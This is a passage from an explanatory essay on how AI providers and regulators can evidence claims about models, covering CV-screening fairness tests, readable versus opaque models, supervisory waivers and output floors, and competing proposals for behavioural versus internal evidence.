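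A provider that rents a closed model can say even less. Punzi and colleagues explain that the AI Act entitles such a provider only to high-level documentation. The AI Office and national authorities get a fuller version, which covers the training methods and the reasons for key design choices. An authority could therefore know more about the model than the company that signs the declaration of conformity. The supplier may also change the model, so the provider should regularly rerun a fixed set of CVs to check for this.

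### An overclaim and its repair

A provider with good test results might still write this:

> The model assesses candidates solely on their experience and does not consider their sex.

To justify "solely", the provider would have to rule out every other factor. "Does not consider" is a claim about the internal computation, which output tests can't establish. The provider could write this instead:

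> In version 3.1, we changed only the first name on 3,000 CVs, from a man's to a woman's. The recommendation changed in 84 pairs. The model recommended inviting only the woman in 45 and only the man in 39, a difference of 0.2 percentage points (95% interval: −0.4 to 0.8). Rerunning unchanged CVs never changed a recommendation. We have not tested other clues to sex, such as hobbies.

The second version is longer, but it shows that the first was false. The outcome depended on the name in 84 cases. Those effects nearly cancelled out, so men and women were invited at almost the same rate.

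Some claims go beyond the evidence however the provider words them. For example, instead of stating that the model has no hidden objective, the provider can only list the tests it ran and explain what they could have missed.

### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that providers shouldn't be in this position. Any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, so Rudin prefers models that people can read directly.

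The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If people mistype 1% of these entries, about 73% of the forms will contain an error. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. Readable rules can still be unfair, but anyone can see that the first one depends on sex and object to it.

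Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate, especially on tables of meaningful inputs. A large recent test supports this. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, compared ten models on the answers of 442,067 Americans to a health survey. The models had to identify who had ever had a heart attack. The readable one was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a learned curve for each input and a table for some pairs of inputs:

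$$\text{score} = b + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

A lender could print all of this model's curves and tables in its file. In the main comparison, the model had an AUROC of 0.843, the same as a neural network, and the best of the ten models had 0.844.

The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. Removing two inputs that often follow a diagnosis of heart trouble, such as a chest scan, lowered every model's score by about 0.05, roughly ten times the spread between the models. Rudin found something similar when predicting failures in New York's power grid. The algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data.

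The readable model also let Bin Tareaf and colleagues see where a fairness gap came from, but they could nearly close the gap without a readable model. The model detected a smaller share of women's heart attacks than of men's, with a gap of 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of 4.3 points, because other inputs carry information about sex. Adjusting the scores for each sex as well reduced it to 1.0. Giving an opaque model a separate threshold for each sex resulted in a gap of 1.1 points.

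Other comparisons are less favourable to readable models. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using F1, a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. An opaque model was best on six, beating the best readable model by 0.004 to 0.064. Simple methods sometimes did much worse. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.224 and the best opaque model 0.638. The study's new readable method scored 0.634 on the same dataset, but it relies on a sparse autoencoder, so it is only as readable as the autoencoder's features.

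*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, dominated on tasks that predict a quantity. The ranking was harder to predict on tasks that sort cases into classes, such as loan decisions, so a lender should try several methods. One candidate is penalised logistic tree regression. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes it as feeding the rules from small decision trees into a model close to an ordinary scorecard.

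People may also fail to understand a model that was meant to be readable. The data scientists, for example, missed faults planted in its charts. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of policy decisions that found readable models no easier to explain than opaque ones.

The evidence is still strong enough to make a readable model the lender's default. The lender should choose an opaque model only if it can show a meaningful gain.

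The screening model is different because its input is free text. Punzi and colleagues describe older systems that match weighted keywords, which are comparatively transparent but capture little of a CV's meaning. As a compromise, a provider could use a language model to fill in a form with entries such as years of relevant experience, then rate the form with a scorecard. Recruiters could check each entry against the CV, and the scoring would be fully documented. But the language model would still determine what counts as relevant, and the form would leave out anything its designers hadn't thought of.

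Rudin suggests two possible laws. The stricter one would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. Which models it banned would depend on how "equally" was defined. Bin Tareaf and colleagues allowed a difference of 0.005 in AUROC, and by that standard the readable model performed as well as all nine others. With a margin of zero, several opaque models would have been legal. The milder law would make companies report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A company could build a poor readable model for the comparison, though Rudin expects fear of criticism to discourage this.

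### What supervisors accept when explanation falls short

Financial supervisors have considered what a firm should do if it wants to use a complex model it can't fully explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS). Insurers could deploy only simple systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. If an insurer relies on a complex system anyway, the IAIS recommends human oversight and guardrails such as better data management. The system should also fail safely or hand over to a person in unfamiliar conditions.

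Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let some models fall short of the usual standard. A bank would first have to show how much better the complex model performs than simpler ones in various scenarios. A supervisor could then grant a waiver if the improvement is clear and large and the gap in explanation is limited. In return, the bank would test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically in extreme situations. The limit on the explanation gap seems to exclude most language models, which are the hardest to explain.

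For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest allowing only certain types of exposure or setting a stricter output floor. A floor limits how far the bank's own model can reduce the requirement. If the standard method gives 100 million euros and the floor is 80%, the bank must hold at least 80 million, even if its model gives 50 million. This limits the damage from a bad model without anyone having to understand it. It works because a standard calculation exists and the main danger is that the model sets the requirement too low.

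Hiring has no standard calculation, but a provider could set a similar limit. For example, a recruiter could read every rejected CV that meets all the requirements in the advertisement. This would catch some wrong rejections, but not unfair choices between qualified candidates.

Human oversight is the weakest of these measures unless someone tests it, because people often accept a system's mistakes. Punzi and colleagues ask providers for evidence that overseers can notice anomalies and override the system. A company could insert 50 deliberately wrong recommendations into recruiters' work and count how many they correct. If they correct 15, the file should include the 30% correction rate, not just state that a human reviews every decision.

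### Competing proposals for what should count as evidence

*The Open-Box Fallacy* goes further than the supervisors. In it, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that authorities shouldn't make permission to use a system depend on understanding its internals. Society licenses surgeons without a theory of how their brains work, relying on exams, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. They propose six conditions for each use of a system: it stays within an approved purpose, someone can check its outputs, someone monitors it, a named party is responsible, affected people can appeal, and there are rules for withdrawing it. Each condition scores 1 if the provider meets and documents it, and 0 if not. The lowest score decides:

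$$VC_{\min} = \min(v_1, v_2, \ldots, v_6)$$

If the screening company met every condition except having rules for withdrawal, its average would be 0.83, but its result would be 0 and it couldn't deploy the system.

This rule prevents a provider from using a high accuracy figure to make up for a missing appeals process. It would also be demanding. Konrad and colleagues rate how well existing regimes in five areas, including credit and employment, cover the six conditions, and each area has at least one "low". If a low rating counted as 0, meeting current rules would not be enough in any of the five areas. Even in medicine, a review they cite found that only 62 of 692 AI devices approved in the United States had documents containing a prospective study of performance after release.

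The comparison with surgeons is weaker because one model can repeat the same mistake for every company that uses it, whereas a surgeon's bad habit affects only that surgeon's patients. Accepting opacity also removes a reason to reduce it, because a provider that spends millions on understanding its model would get the same six scores as one that spends nothing. Konrad and colleagues answer seven objections, but not this one. (Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point to the opposite risk, that banning complex models removes the incentive to develop useful ones.) Rudin's reporting duty would help if providers had to repeat the comparison with a readable model whenever they renewed their permission.

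Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, want to preserve that incentive by basing private oversight on evidence about a model's internals. Developers would build models from separate, sparsely connected parts and log which circuits produced each decision. Certifiers could repeat standard experiments on every new version, insurers could set premiums by how robust the safety-critical circuits are, and buyers could require traceable decisions in their contracts.

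This evidence isn't good enough yet. An insurer can't sensibly base a premium on a circuit that changes with the analyst's settings, and would do better to look at past claims. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that current methods don't scale to the largest models, and warn of "explanation theater", convincing stories that fail under scrutiny. They suggest starting with trial audits of medium-sized open models. That is sensible research, but a certificate based on it today could give false assurance.

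Seth and Sankarapu would change the wording of the law to specify which claims behavioural tests can support, such as measured limits, and which also need evidence from inside the model, such as the absence of a hidden preference.

Their proposed trial shows how hard it is to get that evidence. A provider would make a claim such as "the model reliably refuses detailed help with making bioweapons", and part of the evidence would be a probe with an AUROC of at least 0.95. They think the simpler tests are feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for the largest ones. The example claim is also about behaviour. A successful trial would show that a verifier can reproduce internal evidence, but not that the model has no hidden objective.

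The distinction itself needs no new science, so lawmakers could adopt it now. It would help authorities reject sentences like the one about experience and sex while still accepting measured limits. But providers could avoid proper scrutiny by filing only narrow claims they knew would pass. Authorities would therefore have to specify which groups, input changes and error rates every provider in a field must report.
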